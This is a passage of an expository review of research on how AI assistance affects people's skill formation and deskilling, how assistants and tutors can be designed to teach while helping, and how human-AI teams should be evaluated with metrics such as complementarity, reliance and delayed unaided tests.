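Professionals often use AI for work they don't yet know how to do. Shen and Tamkin (2026, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*) asked 52 mostly junior software developers to complete two coding tasks with Trio, a Python library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the code. In a quiz straight afterwards, without AI, the developers who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. This 17-point gap is about three times the 5.4-point drop in the Turkish exam, although both results are reported as 17%. The developers with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance, so on average they learned less for little or no gain in speed.

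The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. According to Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study, developers without AI ran into more errors and probably learned from fixing them. The seven developers who asked the AI only about concepts averaged 65% on the quiz, compared with 39% for the four who let it do everything. These groups are far too small to support firm advice, and the developers chose their own approach.

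In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, AI help made a much larger difference to the work itself. They gave 573 Boston Consulting Group consultants, most of whom could not program, data-science tasks that ChatGPT could not solve alone. The control group learned to use ordinary online resources such as Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Consultants with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher on coding, 20 higher on statistics and 17 higher on prediction. Those who already had some coding skill matched professional data scientists on coding and statistics.

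When the consultants later answered technical questions without ChatGPT, those who had used it did about as well as the control group. Wiles and colleagues compare ChatGPT to an exoskeleton, a wearable frame that makes someone stronger only while they have it on. The result suggests that the consultants missed a chance to learn, but not that using ChatGPT left them knowing less than their colleagues. The developers, however, learned less than they would have without AI.

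The most worrying result for experienced professionals is that the Polish endoscopists found fewer growths without AI after their clinics introduced it than before. Budzyń and colleagues compared 1,443 procedures. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that, after adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding a growth were 31% lower (95% confidence interval 11% to 47%). The adjustment makes it less likely that a change in the mix of patients explains the drop, but doesn't rule it out.

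A later trial in Norway found no such decline (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*). It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often they found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
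| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Less experienced doctors found more growths with AI. Their unadjusted rate was also higher afterwards than at the start, but this gain disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors, some of whom did only a few procedures in the last phase. Experienced doctors showed no significant change at any stage. Their odds of finding a growth were 7% lower after AI than before, with an interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. A small decline is possible in this group, but one as large as the Polish estimate is unlikely.

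The two studies used different measures of detection, and neither was randomised. The Polish clinics had AI on some days and not others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, quotes the Polish study's suggestion that doctors become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without the AI's help. If that is right, the Polish doctors may have kept their skill but made less effort on days without AI. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Lenharo that the finding needs more research.

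### Workers and students who gained

People can also learn from an AI's advice. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) contrasts the Turkish students with 5,172 customer-support agents whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied. An AI that suggested replies during customer chats helped the agents solve about 15% more problems per hour. New and less skilled agents gained the most.

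The AI sometimes failed for minutes or hours, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could see how the agents managed without it. Agents who had used the AI for only a month were hardly faster during these failures than before they had it. After three months of use, agents finished chats sooner even with the AI down. Those who had followed its suggestions closely got faster in this way, but those who had often ignored them did not. In the fraction experiment, by contrast, the people who relied on the AI most did worst afterwards.

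Tsipursky suggests that agents learned because they could adapt a suggestion, see how the customer reacted and apply the lesson in the next chat, whereas students who copied a solution missed the practice. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly. The failures were rare and may have coincided with unusual chats. The only measure available was how long each chat took, and a shorter chat is not always better.

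Italy's ban on ChatGPT was another abrupt removal of AI. The review *AI and jobs* (2025) describes a study of 36,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub, in which less experienced programmers in Italy worked faster and wrote better code after they lost access. Experienced programmers became slightly slower at routine tasks. The most likely explanation for the less experienced group's improvement is that ChatGPT had been hindering their work while they used it, so the result is weak evidence about lasting skill.

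Some randomised trials of AI teaching are more clearly positive. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people worked on mathematics problems. Scores rose by 17% among those who received help written by ChatGPT and by about 2% among those who received no help. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors, human tutors and no tutoring for the GRE, a US graduate admissions test, and found equivalent gains from the AI and human tutors.

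*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports that, in a trial with 165 British pupils, those who learned mathematics from Google's LearnLM did at least as well as those with human tutors. But expert tutors checked every message and could rewrite it, so the trial tested supervised AI. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports that British teenagers who revised with an AI tutor wrote better answers in science. The company that sells the tutor paid for that evaluation, and some pupils dropped out.

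*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports a small trial that, unlike the fraction experiment, randomised how students used the AI. In it, 95 undergraduates reviewed material on construction engineering. On a test taken without AI, students who had reviewed with only an AI assistant did about as well as students who had only lecture slides (0.09 standard deviations higher). Students who also had a structured guide to prompting the AI scored 0.86 standard deviations higher than the slides-only group. With roughly 30 students in each group, the true benefit could be much smaller, but the result supports the idea that how people use an AI affects what they learn.

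### Why the meta-analyses do not settle the question

Researchers would normally use meta-analyses to weigh such conflicting results. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) identifies 39 meta-analyses of AI in education, all of which report substantial benefits. Patrick O'Neill, a professor at Ivy Tech Community College in Indiana, audited 14 of them and found serious flaws. He presented the results with two other education researchers in October 2026.

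Many of the studies inside these meta-analyses did not test whether AI improved learning. In one, nursing students who spent three hours a week studying with an instructor and AI did better than students who had no study sessions at all, so the extra teaching alone may explain the difference. Another measured whether students felt less anxious after talking to a chatbot. O'Neill also found impossible statistics and references to papers that do not exist. A journal has since withdrawn one of the 39 meta-analyses, but the 14 he examined had already been cited more than 3,000 times.

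Studies with disappointing results may also go unpublished. O'Neill found that two-thirds of journals' calls for papers on AI in education specifically invited work on its benefits. Bartoš and colleagues, in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, examined 1,840 results from 67 meta-analyses and found strong evidence of severe publication bias. The results varied so much that an average would mean little. Averaging chatbots like GPT Base with tutors like GPT Tutor, for example, would hide the main finding of the Turkish experiment.

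These criticisms do not show that AI fails to help students. The National Education Policy Center's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education* quotes Bartoš and colleagues as saying that a benefit is plausible but the evidence is too weak to guide schools. For now, a few well-designed trials that test students after the AI is taken away are more informative than the pooled average of hundreds of mixed studies.

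### Lost practice, lost persistence and mistaken confidence

The simplest explanation for the harm is that people who are given an answer miss the practice of working it out. In the Turkish school, the message students most often sent to GPT Base was "What is the answer?", and GPT Base answered correctly only 51% of the time.

Bastani and colleagues used GPT Base's mistakes to test a rival explanation, that it had taught students wrong methods. If it had, students should have done worst on exam problems whose practice versions GPT Base often got wrong through faulty reasoning. The researchers found no significant evidence of this. During practice, GPT Base's arithmetic errors lowered students' scores about as much as its reasoning errors did, although students who followed the working should have caught more of the arithmetic errors. Both results suggest that students were copying.

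However, the estimates are imprecise. For problems where GPT Base made no mistakes, the estimated drop in exam scores was 3.5 points, which could be due to chance. Copying is therefore the better explanation for the drop, but wrong answers may have contributed.

People who copy an AI's answers also make fewer mistakes to learn from. The fraction experiments showed the correct solution after every wrong answer, so people without AI, who made more mistakes, saw more corrections. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) examined practice more directly, using logic puzzles. It varied the cost of asking an AI for help, and people asked more often when the cost was lower. Those who asked did worse once the AI was gone, and those who did more of the reasoning themselves improved more. The analysis adjusted for people's initial ability, but the study randomised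 only the cost, so people who chose to ask may have differed in other ways, such as interest in the puzzles.

Liu and colleagues propose that people also give up sooner after using AI. In the first experiment, the share of problems solved was 17 points lower among people who had used AI, with 9 points due to skipped problems and 8 to wrong answers. The split was also about even in the other two experiments. Giving up can therefore explain at most about half of the harm, and in the better-designed fraction experiment the difference in skipping could be due to chance.

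They suggest two reasons why people might give up. Someone used to instant answers may find the same problem more tiresome to solve alone, and someone who never works alone may not find out what they can do. The experiments did not test either idea. People may also have been annoyed to lose a useful tool in the middle of a task that paid the same however well they did. The control group in the second experiment lost a sidebar too, but it contained only solutions they had already seen. Testing people again the next day would help separate a passing annoyance from a lasting change.

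Mistaken confidence could make these problems worse by leading people to stop studying too early. Students who used GPT Base did not think they had learned less than the control group, and students who used GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better in the exam. After using ChatGPT, the consultants were worse than their control group at predicting which problems it could solve. The studies did not measure whether these misjudgements changed how much anyone practised later.

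### Skills that fade and skills that never form

A doctor who detects fewer growths after years of success may have lost a skill, while a developer who has never understood Trio didn't have that skill to begin with. To show a loss, researchers need to test the same people before and after they use AI, but to show that a skill never formed, they need to compare people who learned with and without AI.

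By this standard, the experiments with students and developers are about skills that people failed to acquire. The adults in the fraction experiments had learned fractions years before and are unlikely to have forgotten them in fifteen minutes, so missed practice or lower effort explains their results better. The Polish study is the main evidence that AI erodes existing skills, and the Norwegian trial is evidence against that claim.

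Older software shows that such a loss can happen over a longer period. Lenharo describes accountants who had relied for more than a decade on an automated system that did not use AI. When the system was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. No experiment with today's AI has lasted nearly as long.

Medical educators worry more about trainees, who might never learn to work alone if they always have AI. Early evidence from endoscopy is mildly reassuring. The less experienced doctors in Norway were no worse after using AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better results in later colonoscopies among doctors who had trained with AI. That study used existing records from only six doctors, so differences between them could explain the result.

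### Does it matter if the AI stays available?

If people will always have the AI, a decline in what they can do alone may be acceptable. Suppose an AI raises a doctor's detection rate by 4 percentage points when it is on, but dependence on it lowers the rate by 6 points when it is off. On average, patients are better off if the AI is on for more than 60% of procedures. But the experienced doctors in Norway gained nothing from the AI, so for doctors like them there would be no benefit to offset any loss of skill.

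People may also need the skill to supervise the AI. If an AI gets 95 of 100 cases right, a person who catches three of its five mistakes leaves two, while a less skilled person who catches only one leaves four. The loss of skill doubles the errors even though the AI is always available. The developers' poor results at finding faults in code are therefore more serious than a failure to remember commands, which an AI can easily supply. Pilots face the same problem with autopilot, and Bastani and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration advised them to limit its use so they could still fly safely when it failed.

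Some skills matter mainly because others depend on them. An adult can leave fractions to a calculator, but Liu and colleagues argue that a child who never masters them will not be able to do algebra. Junior programmers may face a similar problem if they hand an AI the simple tasks that would have taught them to judge its more difficult work.

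## How can an agent teach while it helps?

A designer who wants people to decide well now and become more capable can let the AI choose how much help to give each time. If the AI withheld every answer, people would get plenty of practice, but few would use it for real work. Choosing how much to help is a sequential decision problem, because the help a person gets today affects how much they will need tomorrow.

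### Weighing an answer against a skill

The state describes the current task and includes an estimate of the person's skill. The actions are kinds of help, such as nothing, a hint, an explanation or the answer. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use this reward:

reward = (1 − λ) × today's result + λ × later unaided result

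Each result is 1 if the person is right and 0 if not. The designer chooses λ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the later result counts.

Suppose someone does not know the method for a certain kind of problem. Alone, they solve 20% of these problems by luck, but once they learn the method they will solve all of them. They get help with one problem and then face others alone. The table uses invented numbers for the effects of each kind of help, and its last three columns show the average total number of problems the person solves.

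| Help | Solves the first problem | Learns the method | Total with no later problems | Total with 2 later problems | Total with 5 later problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 10% | 0.20 | 0.76 | 1.60 |
| Hint | 60% | 40% | 0.60 | 1.64 | 3.20 |
| Explanation | 80% | 30% | 0.80 | 1.68 | 3.00 |
| Answer | 100% | 5% | 1.00 | 1.48 | 2.20 |

Giving the answer is best if only today's problem counts, giving an explanation is best if the person will face two later problems, and giving a hint is best if they will face five. The difference in learning grows over several rounds of help. After three hints, the person has a 78% chance of knowing the method, compared with 14% after three answers. With hints, they solve about 0.8 fewer problems correctly during practice, but gain about 0.5 of a correct solution on each problem they later face alone. Giving the answer would always be best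 if the AI were always available and always right.

The AI also has to estimate whether the person knows the method. If its estimate starts at 50%, a correct solution raises it to 83% if the person had no help and to 63% if they had a hint, but leaves it at 50% if the AI had already given the answer. An assistant that always gives the answer therefore can't tell when the person no longer needs it.

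*AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) analyses a similar trade-off, in which the AI chooses what information a person considers. The more weight the AI gives to future decisions, the more it should show people useful information that they do not yet know how to interpret.

### Learning which kind of help to give

In practice, nobody knows the numbers in such a table, so Buçinca and colleagues estimated them from data. Their participants chose which of two sets of exercises would better suit a fictional person, given that person's health, goals and preferences. The AI could offer an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, a button that revealed both, or no help.

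The researchers first had 142 online participants each answer 33 questions. Participants received a randomly chosen kind of help on 24 questions and answered the other nine without help, as a test. The AI's recommendations were right 75% of the time. Within each half of the session, a participant always got the same kind of help on a given topic, such as safety, so that the researchers could link that kind of help to later test answers on the topic.

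They then used Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the long-term reward, Q, for each kind of help in each situation. After each recorded decision, it updates the estimate:

new Q = old Q + α × (reward + γ × best Q in the next situation − old Q)

Here α sets the size of the update and γ is the discount factor, as in an assistance game. For the accuracy policy, the researchers set λ and γ to 0, so only the current decision mattered. For the learning policy, they set λ to 1 and γ to 0.99.

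They trained separate policies for people with a high and a low need for cognition (the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking). The policies optimised for accuracy were similar for both groups. They usually gave a recommendation with an explanation when the AI was right, and often gave no help when it was wrong. The policies optimised for learning differed, and more often gave people with a low need for cognition an explanation alone or the button. During data collection, this group clicked the button only 21% of the time when it was available, compared with 52% for the other group, so for them it was often the same as no help.

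Two experiments tested the policies on new people. Ordinary support here means a recommendation with an explanation on every question.

| Comparison | Experiment 1 (316 people) | Experiment 2 (964 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy policy against ordinary support, on decisions with help | Better | Better |
| Learning policy against ordinary support, on the later unaided test | No significant difference | No significant difference |
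| Learning policy against accuracy policy, on the later unaided test | Better only for people with a low need for cognition | No significant difference |

The accuracy policy even produced complementarity in some groups. In the first experiment, people with a high need for cognition scored 75% with it, compared with 59% alone and 71% for the AI. But the policy's state included whether the AI's recommendation was right, information that no real system would have. With only two options, a system with that information could have been right every time by switching its recommendation whenever it was wrong. The researchers acknowledge that this simplification is unrealistic. A real system would have to rely on its own uncertainty, so the gain would probably be smaller.

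Harvard's engineering school (SEAS) describes a study of this method with more than 1,000 participants. These are the same 316 and 964 people from the first two tests, so the later journal article does not add a third test of whether the policies can teach.

### Why learning was harder to optimise

The learning policy was based on much weaker data. Every decision provided evidence of whether a kind of help improved accuracy, but during data collection only one later test question per topic measured its effect on learning. The 142 participants made 3,408 decisions in the part of the study that varied the help, an average of about 13 for each combination of the 64 situations and four kinds of help.

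The second experiment also gave people less opportunity to learn, with 15 questions between the tests instead of 21. The explanations may also have been too narrow. They taught facts, such as pilates improving flexibility, but the task also required people to weigh a person's goals against that person's preferences.

A policy can only choose among the kinds of help available to it, and the researchers attribute much of the weak result to this limit. In a revised manuscript, *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, they say they knew of only one technique, explaining without recommending, that a study had shown to help people learn from decision support. In the second experiment, people with a low need for cognition learned more from explanations alone than from ordinary support, but they also followed the AI more often when it was wrong. A comparison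 of all six versions of the system found no significant difference in learning, so the benefit of explanations alone is tentative.

### Explaining the mistake a person is likely to make

A better explanation would give the policy a better option. Most AI explanations list the reasons for a recommendation, including many the person already knows. Buçinca and most of the same team instead tried to address the person's likely mistake, in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024).

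The system has four parts. One model chooses the best option, and another predicts what an average person would choose. A third part finds the relevant differences between the two choices, and a language model turns these into a short explanation. For someone who wants to become more flexible, the system might explain why Pilates is better than running, without mentioning that both help with weight loss.

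In an experiment with 628 people, those who received these contrastive explanations improved more at making decisions alone than those who received ordinary ones, and their decisions with the AI were just as accurate. Asking people for their own choice first and then comparing it with the AI's worked about as well, but made them feel less competent and less in control. Predicting their likely choice instead therefore avoided some of the irritation that cognitive forcing can cause.

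Comparing the best option with an alternative may matter more than predicting which option the person would likely choose. People learned less when the explanation used a random alternative instead of the predicted choice, but the difference was only marginally significant. The model predicted the average person's choice, and a model of each user might work better. The experiment measured learning within a single session, so it doesn't show whether the skill lasts.

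### Matching a partner's skill

Chess has good models of the mistakes people make at different levels. The Maia models, released in 2020, predict the move a person would play, whereas an ordinary engine looks for the best move. Each Maia model learned from games between online players of similar strength. A chess teacher could compare Maia's prediction with a strong engine's choice to find positions where players at a given level tend to go wrong.

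Knowing how a weaker player is likely to move can help a strong player cooperate with them. Suppose the two take turns moving for the same side. One move gives them a 90% chance of winning if the weaker partner finds the only good follow-up, and 20% otherwise. A safer move gives them a 70% chance whatever the partner does. If the partner finds the good follow-up 30% of the time, the first move wins only 41% of games (0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 20%). A standard engine would still choose it, because it evaluates moves as if its partner played as well as it does.

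In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade and colleagues (2024) built agents that take a weaker partner into account. In two collaborative versions of chess, these agents outperformed a leading engine based on AlphaZero, although they were weaker at ordinary chess. But the weaker partners were also chess programs, so the results do not show how well the agents would play with people. The agents also work around a partner's weakness but do not reduce it.

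Advice can fail for the same reason. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) shows in a toy environment that suggesting the best action at each step can leave a user worse off than no help. A user might accept the first step of a difficult plan but reject the second. The paper's assistant therefore estimates how likely the user is to accept a suggestion and what they will do otherwise.

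### Teaching experts something new

When the student is already an expert, an AI may know things that no human teacher does. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for new chess ideas inside AlphaZero (*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023 preprint; published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025). They searched its internal representations for patterns that influenced its moves, then kept those that a weaker network could learn from examples and that seemed more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

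They then found positions that illustrated each idea and showed them to four leading grandmasters. The grandmasters tried to solve some of the positions and then studied AlphaZero's moves. All four did better when they tried new positions based on the same ideas.

Four people are enough to show that some experts can get better at positions chosen in this way, but too few to estimate how much a typical grandmaster would gain. If each had an even chance of improving by luck, all four would improve one time in 16. The study had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so familiarity with the puzzles could explain some of the improvement. It also didn't test whether the grandmasters went on to win more games.

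### Tutors that withhold the answer

Chess programs can compare moves precisely, but most teaching happens in conversation. To stop a language model from just giving the answer, developers can instruct it, as Bastani and colleagues did with GPT Tutor, or train it further on examples of good teaching. Google did both with LearnLM. In the British trial described in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, LearnLM was instructed to ask questions that would lead students to find their own mistakes. It also received the problem the student had attempted, the student's wrong answer and an account of the misconception behind it.

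Pupils aged 13 to 15 received help after getting a maths question wrong. The table shows how they did next.

| | Pre-written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, checked by a tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on a second attempt at the same question | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Right on the first question of the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Both kinds of tutoring beat hints by much more on the original question than on the next topic, so success straight after help overstates what pupils have learned. LearnLM's 5.5-point lead over human tutors on the next topic has a 95% credible interval from −1.4 to 12.4, which includes zero. In a newer study on Eedi, the platform used in this trial, an AI tutor matched human tutors at helping pupils in the moment but did not raise their standardised test scores, according to The 74's *5 things you should know about new AI tutor study* (2026).

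An AI can also coach human tutors. Tutor CoPilot gives them suggestions during a lesson. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports that it raised the share of students who mastered a topic by 4 percentage points, with the largest gains among students of the least experienced tutors. Some tutors may learn from such suggestions. In the LearnLM trial, three of the five tutors interviewed said they had picked up new ways of teaching, though the trial did not test whether they taught better without the AI.

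Oreopoulos and Low also ran the longest trial of an AI tutor in ordinary schools. They randomly chose which year groups in 18 Tennessee middle schools would use Khan Academy's maths exercises in their remedial lessons. Students in those year groups also had access to Khanmigo, a chatbot that gives hints and asks questions but withholds answers. Over two years, the programme raised test scores by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations per school year. Earlier estimates for Khan Academy without the AI were similar, so the exercises alone could explain the gain.

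The students rarely used the tutor. In the second year, 96% tried it at least once, but the typical student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In the worked example above, if people took up a hint 17% of the time, they would have a 15% chance of learning the method, half the chance they would have if they read an explanation.

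An AI tutor can also replace better ways of studying. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, Jing Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) studied 2,379 American undergraduates whose instructors were randomly assigned to teach with or without an AI tutor. Among classes in the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and activity on the course website by 0.90. With only 30 instructors, differences in teaching or grading could have affected the size of the drop, but the result is a reason not to assume that AI tutors are harmless.

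Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counts 52 studies that can support causal conclusions, up from 20 in its previous edition eight months earlier. That earlier edition, by Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), found tutors that guide students through the steps more promising than general chatbots. The Tennessee trial is consistent with this finding, because a tutor has little chance to teach students who ignore it.

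### When people just want the answer

One objection to a tutor that withholds answers is that many people want them. In one exchange that Oreopoulos and Low paraphrase, a student demanded the solution because they had already got the problem wrong and saw no point in redoing it. A student who gets only questions from one chatbot can also switch to another. But only a minority of messages to Khanmigo asked for answers, and the more common problem was that students did not ask for help at all.

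One option is to make the tutor harder to ignore. In January 2026, Khan Academy set Khanmigo to open automatically during exercises, but this made no detectable difference to how often students wrote to it. Khan Academy has since redesigned it to take a more active part in practice. In a separate experiment with one class, Oreopoulos, Low and others required some students to use an AI tutor after making mistakes. The AI's help improved accuracy on the next question, but its effect on a test a week later was small and uncertain.

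Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, argues in *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI* that Khanmigo worked as intended for students who engaged with it, but students who choose to discuss their mistakes are probably more motivated to begin with. The same problem affects the more hopeful results for Goblins, an AI maths tutor that talks with students aloud. Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that half of 6,000 students in Arizona used Goblins for at least two problems a week, and that these students scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students who used it less. Their teachers chose the problems, which may have helped keep them involved. But getting students to use a tutor may not be enough. Oreopoulos and Low describe a study in which human tutors encouraged children to use an AI reading tutor, which raised usage but not achievement.

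An AI tutor could also judge better when to stop asking questions. In the LearnLM trial, human tutors most often edited messages to avoid exasperating the pupil (44% of edits). One tutor said LearnLM kept asking why an answer was right when the pupil understood it and wanted to move on. The state in the decision problem should therefore include the pupil's patience as well as their skill.

People's preferences are also a poor guide to how much they learn. In the second experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people with a high need for cognition believed they had learned more with the accuracy policy than with the learning policy, but their test scores did not differ significantly between the two. In the first experiment, among people with a low need for cognition, those who enjoyed the task more tended to learn more, so teaching need not be unpleasant.

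People are sometimes right to want just the answer. Someone filling in a tax form they will never see again gains little from learning how it works, and in the worked example, giving the answer is best when the user has no later problems to solve. An assistant could ask whether the user wants to learn or just to finish. For schoolwork, a teacher may be better placed to decide, because a student who is keen to finish is unlikely to consider next month's exam.

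## How should an assistive agent be evaluated?

An assistant for tax forms and a tutor for exams have different aims, so no single score suits both. The same assistant can also look helpful on one measure and harmful on another.

### One set of answers, several scores

Suppose a person and an AI each answer 100 yes-or-no questions. Both are right on 62, only the AI is right on 23, only the person on 8, and neither on 7. The person alone scores 70 and the AI alone scores 85.

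The person then sees the AI's answers and can change their own. They switch to the AI's answer on 16 of the 23 questions where only the AI was right, and keep their own on 2 of the 8 where only they were right. If they also keep every answer that matched the AI's, they score 62 + 16 + 2 = 80 with the AI's help.

| Metric | Formula | Result | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over the person alone | team − person | 80 − 70 = +10 | Whether the AI alone would do better |
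| Gain over the better of the two | team − higher of person and AI | 80 − 85 = −5 | Whether the AI could be left to do the job alone |
| Correct switching | switches to the AI's right answer ÷ cases where only the AI was right | 16/23 = 70% | How often the person accepts wrong advice |
| Correct self-reliance | own right answers kept ÷ cases where only the person was right | 2/8 = 25% | How often the person rejects right advice |
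| Ceiling | cases where at least one was right | 62 + 23 + 8 = 93 | Whether anyone could tell which one was right |

The first two rows measure augmentation and complementarity in points. The formulas for correct switching and correct self-reliance come from *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), which calls them relative positive AI reliance and relative positive self-reliance. Both formulas leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start because, as *Explain To Decide* (2023) points out, counting how often people follow correct advice can't separate good judgement from prior agreement. The person in the example ends up agreeing with 78 of the AI's 85 right answers, or 92%, but they already had 62 of those answers themselves.

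Correct switching and correct self-reliance have to be read together. The person accepted the AI's answer in 70% of the disagreements when the AI was right and 75% (6 of 8) when it was wrong, so they showed no ability to tell good advice from bad. They switched on 22 of the 31 disagreements and got 18 of the 31 right, while switching on 22 at random would get 18.6 right on average. Their 10-point gain came from the AI being right more often than they were, and reporting only the gain would hide this.

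Other common measures describe how much people rely on an AI without showing whether they should. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two of them. The switch fraction is the share of disagreements on which the person adopts the AI's answer, here 22/31 or 71%. For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

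A valuer who first prices a house at £200,000, sees the AI's estimate of £300,000 and settles on £240,000 has a weight of advice of 0.4. Whether that is too much or too little reliance depends on whose estimate was closer to the truth. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, researchers have done little to establish which measures of appropriate reliance are valid across different fields.

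### Adding time and later ability

None of these scores counts the effort that people put in. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, propose subtracting it:

net gain = gain − λ × cost

Here λ is the smallest gain per unit of cost that an organisation would accept. They measure the gain over the better of the two, but the formula also works for the gain over the person alone. Suppose considering the AI's advice takes an extra minute per question, so the person spends 100 extra minutes to get 10 more answers right. If the organisation wants at least 5 extra right answers for that time, λ is 0.05 and the net gain is 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 5. If it wants at least 15, the net gain is −5 and the advice isn't worth the time. Minutes are easy to record but leave out mental effort, and counting right answers treats every mistake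 as equally serious.

The effect on unaided performance needs a later test and a control group that practised without the AI:

effect on unaided performance = later score of AI users − later score of control group

Suppose both groups started at 70. A month later, working alone, the AI users score 66 and the control group scores 72, so the AI's effect is −6 points. Comparing the AI users only with their own starting score would give −4, because it would miss the 2 points they could have gained through ordinary practice. If the aim was to prepare people for an exam, the AI left them worse prepared, even though it had earlier raised scores by 10 points.

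A later test can also separate retention from transfer. Retention is how well people still do on the kinds of question they practised, and transfer is how well they do on kinds they did not. Suppose the AI users score 70% on familiar kinds and 62% on new ones, while the control group scores 74% and 70%. The effect is −4 points on retention and −8 on transfer, which suggests that the AI users learned some procedures but less of the reasoning behind them. People can pass a retention test with memorised methods. Transfer results depend on how different the researchers make the new questions.

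### Which design answers which question

| Part of the study | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Random assignment to work with or without the AI | Did the AI cause the difference? |
| A group of people working alone | Does the AI help the person? |
| A test of the AI alone on the same cases | Does the person add anything to the AI? |
| A first answer recorded before the advice | Did the advice change the person's answer for better or worse? |
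| A delayed test without the AI | Did people gain or lose ability? |

An AI's score when tested alone depends on how researchers ask the questions. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), whose data Kong and colleagues later used to study trust, tested GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8b on 396 multiple-choice questions. When the models had to reply with a single letter, their scores differed from those of people using them by 21 points on average. When the models could answer freely, the difference fell to 10 points. Testing the AI in a format that lowers its score could therefore create a false appearance of complementarity.

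Measuring correct switching requires recording a first answer, but this may change how people use the advice, as cognitive forcing does. Chang and colleagues dealt with this by randomly assigning people either to answer first or to go straight to the chatbot. With the AI's help, those who answered first corrected 54% of their wrong answers, but they also changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. The other group was closer to how people usually use a chatbot, but these rates can't be calculated for it because there are no first answers to compare.

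With a chatbot, the AI's answer also depends on what the person asks. On its own, GPT-4o answered some of the questions correctly in all 50 trials, but people using it got those questions wrong in more than 300 conversations. It had given the right answer in only 36% of those conversations. In the rest, it gave a wrong answer or no clear answer, often because the person had left out part of the question. Researchers who calculated correct switching from the AI's solo answers would wrongly count these people as having rejected correct advice.

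### What small studies can detect

Suppose 30 people use an AI, 30 do not, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups' average scores then extends about 8 points either way. The 6-point loss in unaided performance in the example would have an interval from about −14 to +2, so the researchers would report no significant effect. They would need about 98 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point loss, and about 390 per group for a 3-point loss.

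Correct self-reliance is even harder to estimate, because it depends on the few cases where the AI is wrong and the person is right. If people keep their right answers in 2 of 8 such cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 59%. Researchers can include more cases that the AI gets wrong, but people may then learn to distrust it more than they would in ordinary use.

### Benchmarks with people in them

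Most AI benchmarks include none of these comparisons, because they test the model alone. *Position* (Haupt and Brynjolfsson, 2025) argues for more "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI solve a task together. Its main reason is that researchers improve what they measure, so testing AI only on its own encourages researchers to build replacements for people. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* adds that models soon reach top scores on exam-style tests, which can't show whether a person could understand and check the output.

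A centaur evaluation specifies who takes part, what the person and the AI can each see and do, and how to score the result. Haupt and Brynjolfsson summarise performance as

Y = f(K, L)

where K is the AI's budget of computing or text and L is minutes of human time. The person alone is f(0, L), the AI alone is f(K, 0), and the two together are f(K, L). In the worked example these are 70, 85 and 80, so adding the person's time to the AI lowers the score by 5. Varying L would show how much each extra minute of human time is worth.

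Ranking AIs by the team's score would not necessarily encourage augmentation. The easiest way to raise the score of 80 is for the person to accept every answer from the AI, which gives 85 but makes the person unnecessary. *CentaurEval* (2025) avoids this by using coding tasks that neither side can do well alone. Each task includes something that current coding agents rarely solve and enough repetitive work to be inefficient by hand. These tasks make the person's contribution visible, but they can't show how much of ordinary programming needs both a person and an AI. The benchmark would also need new tasks as agents learned to solve the existing ones.

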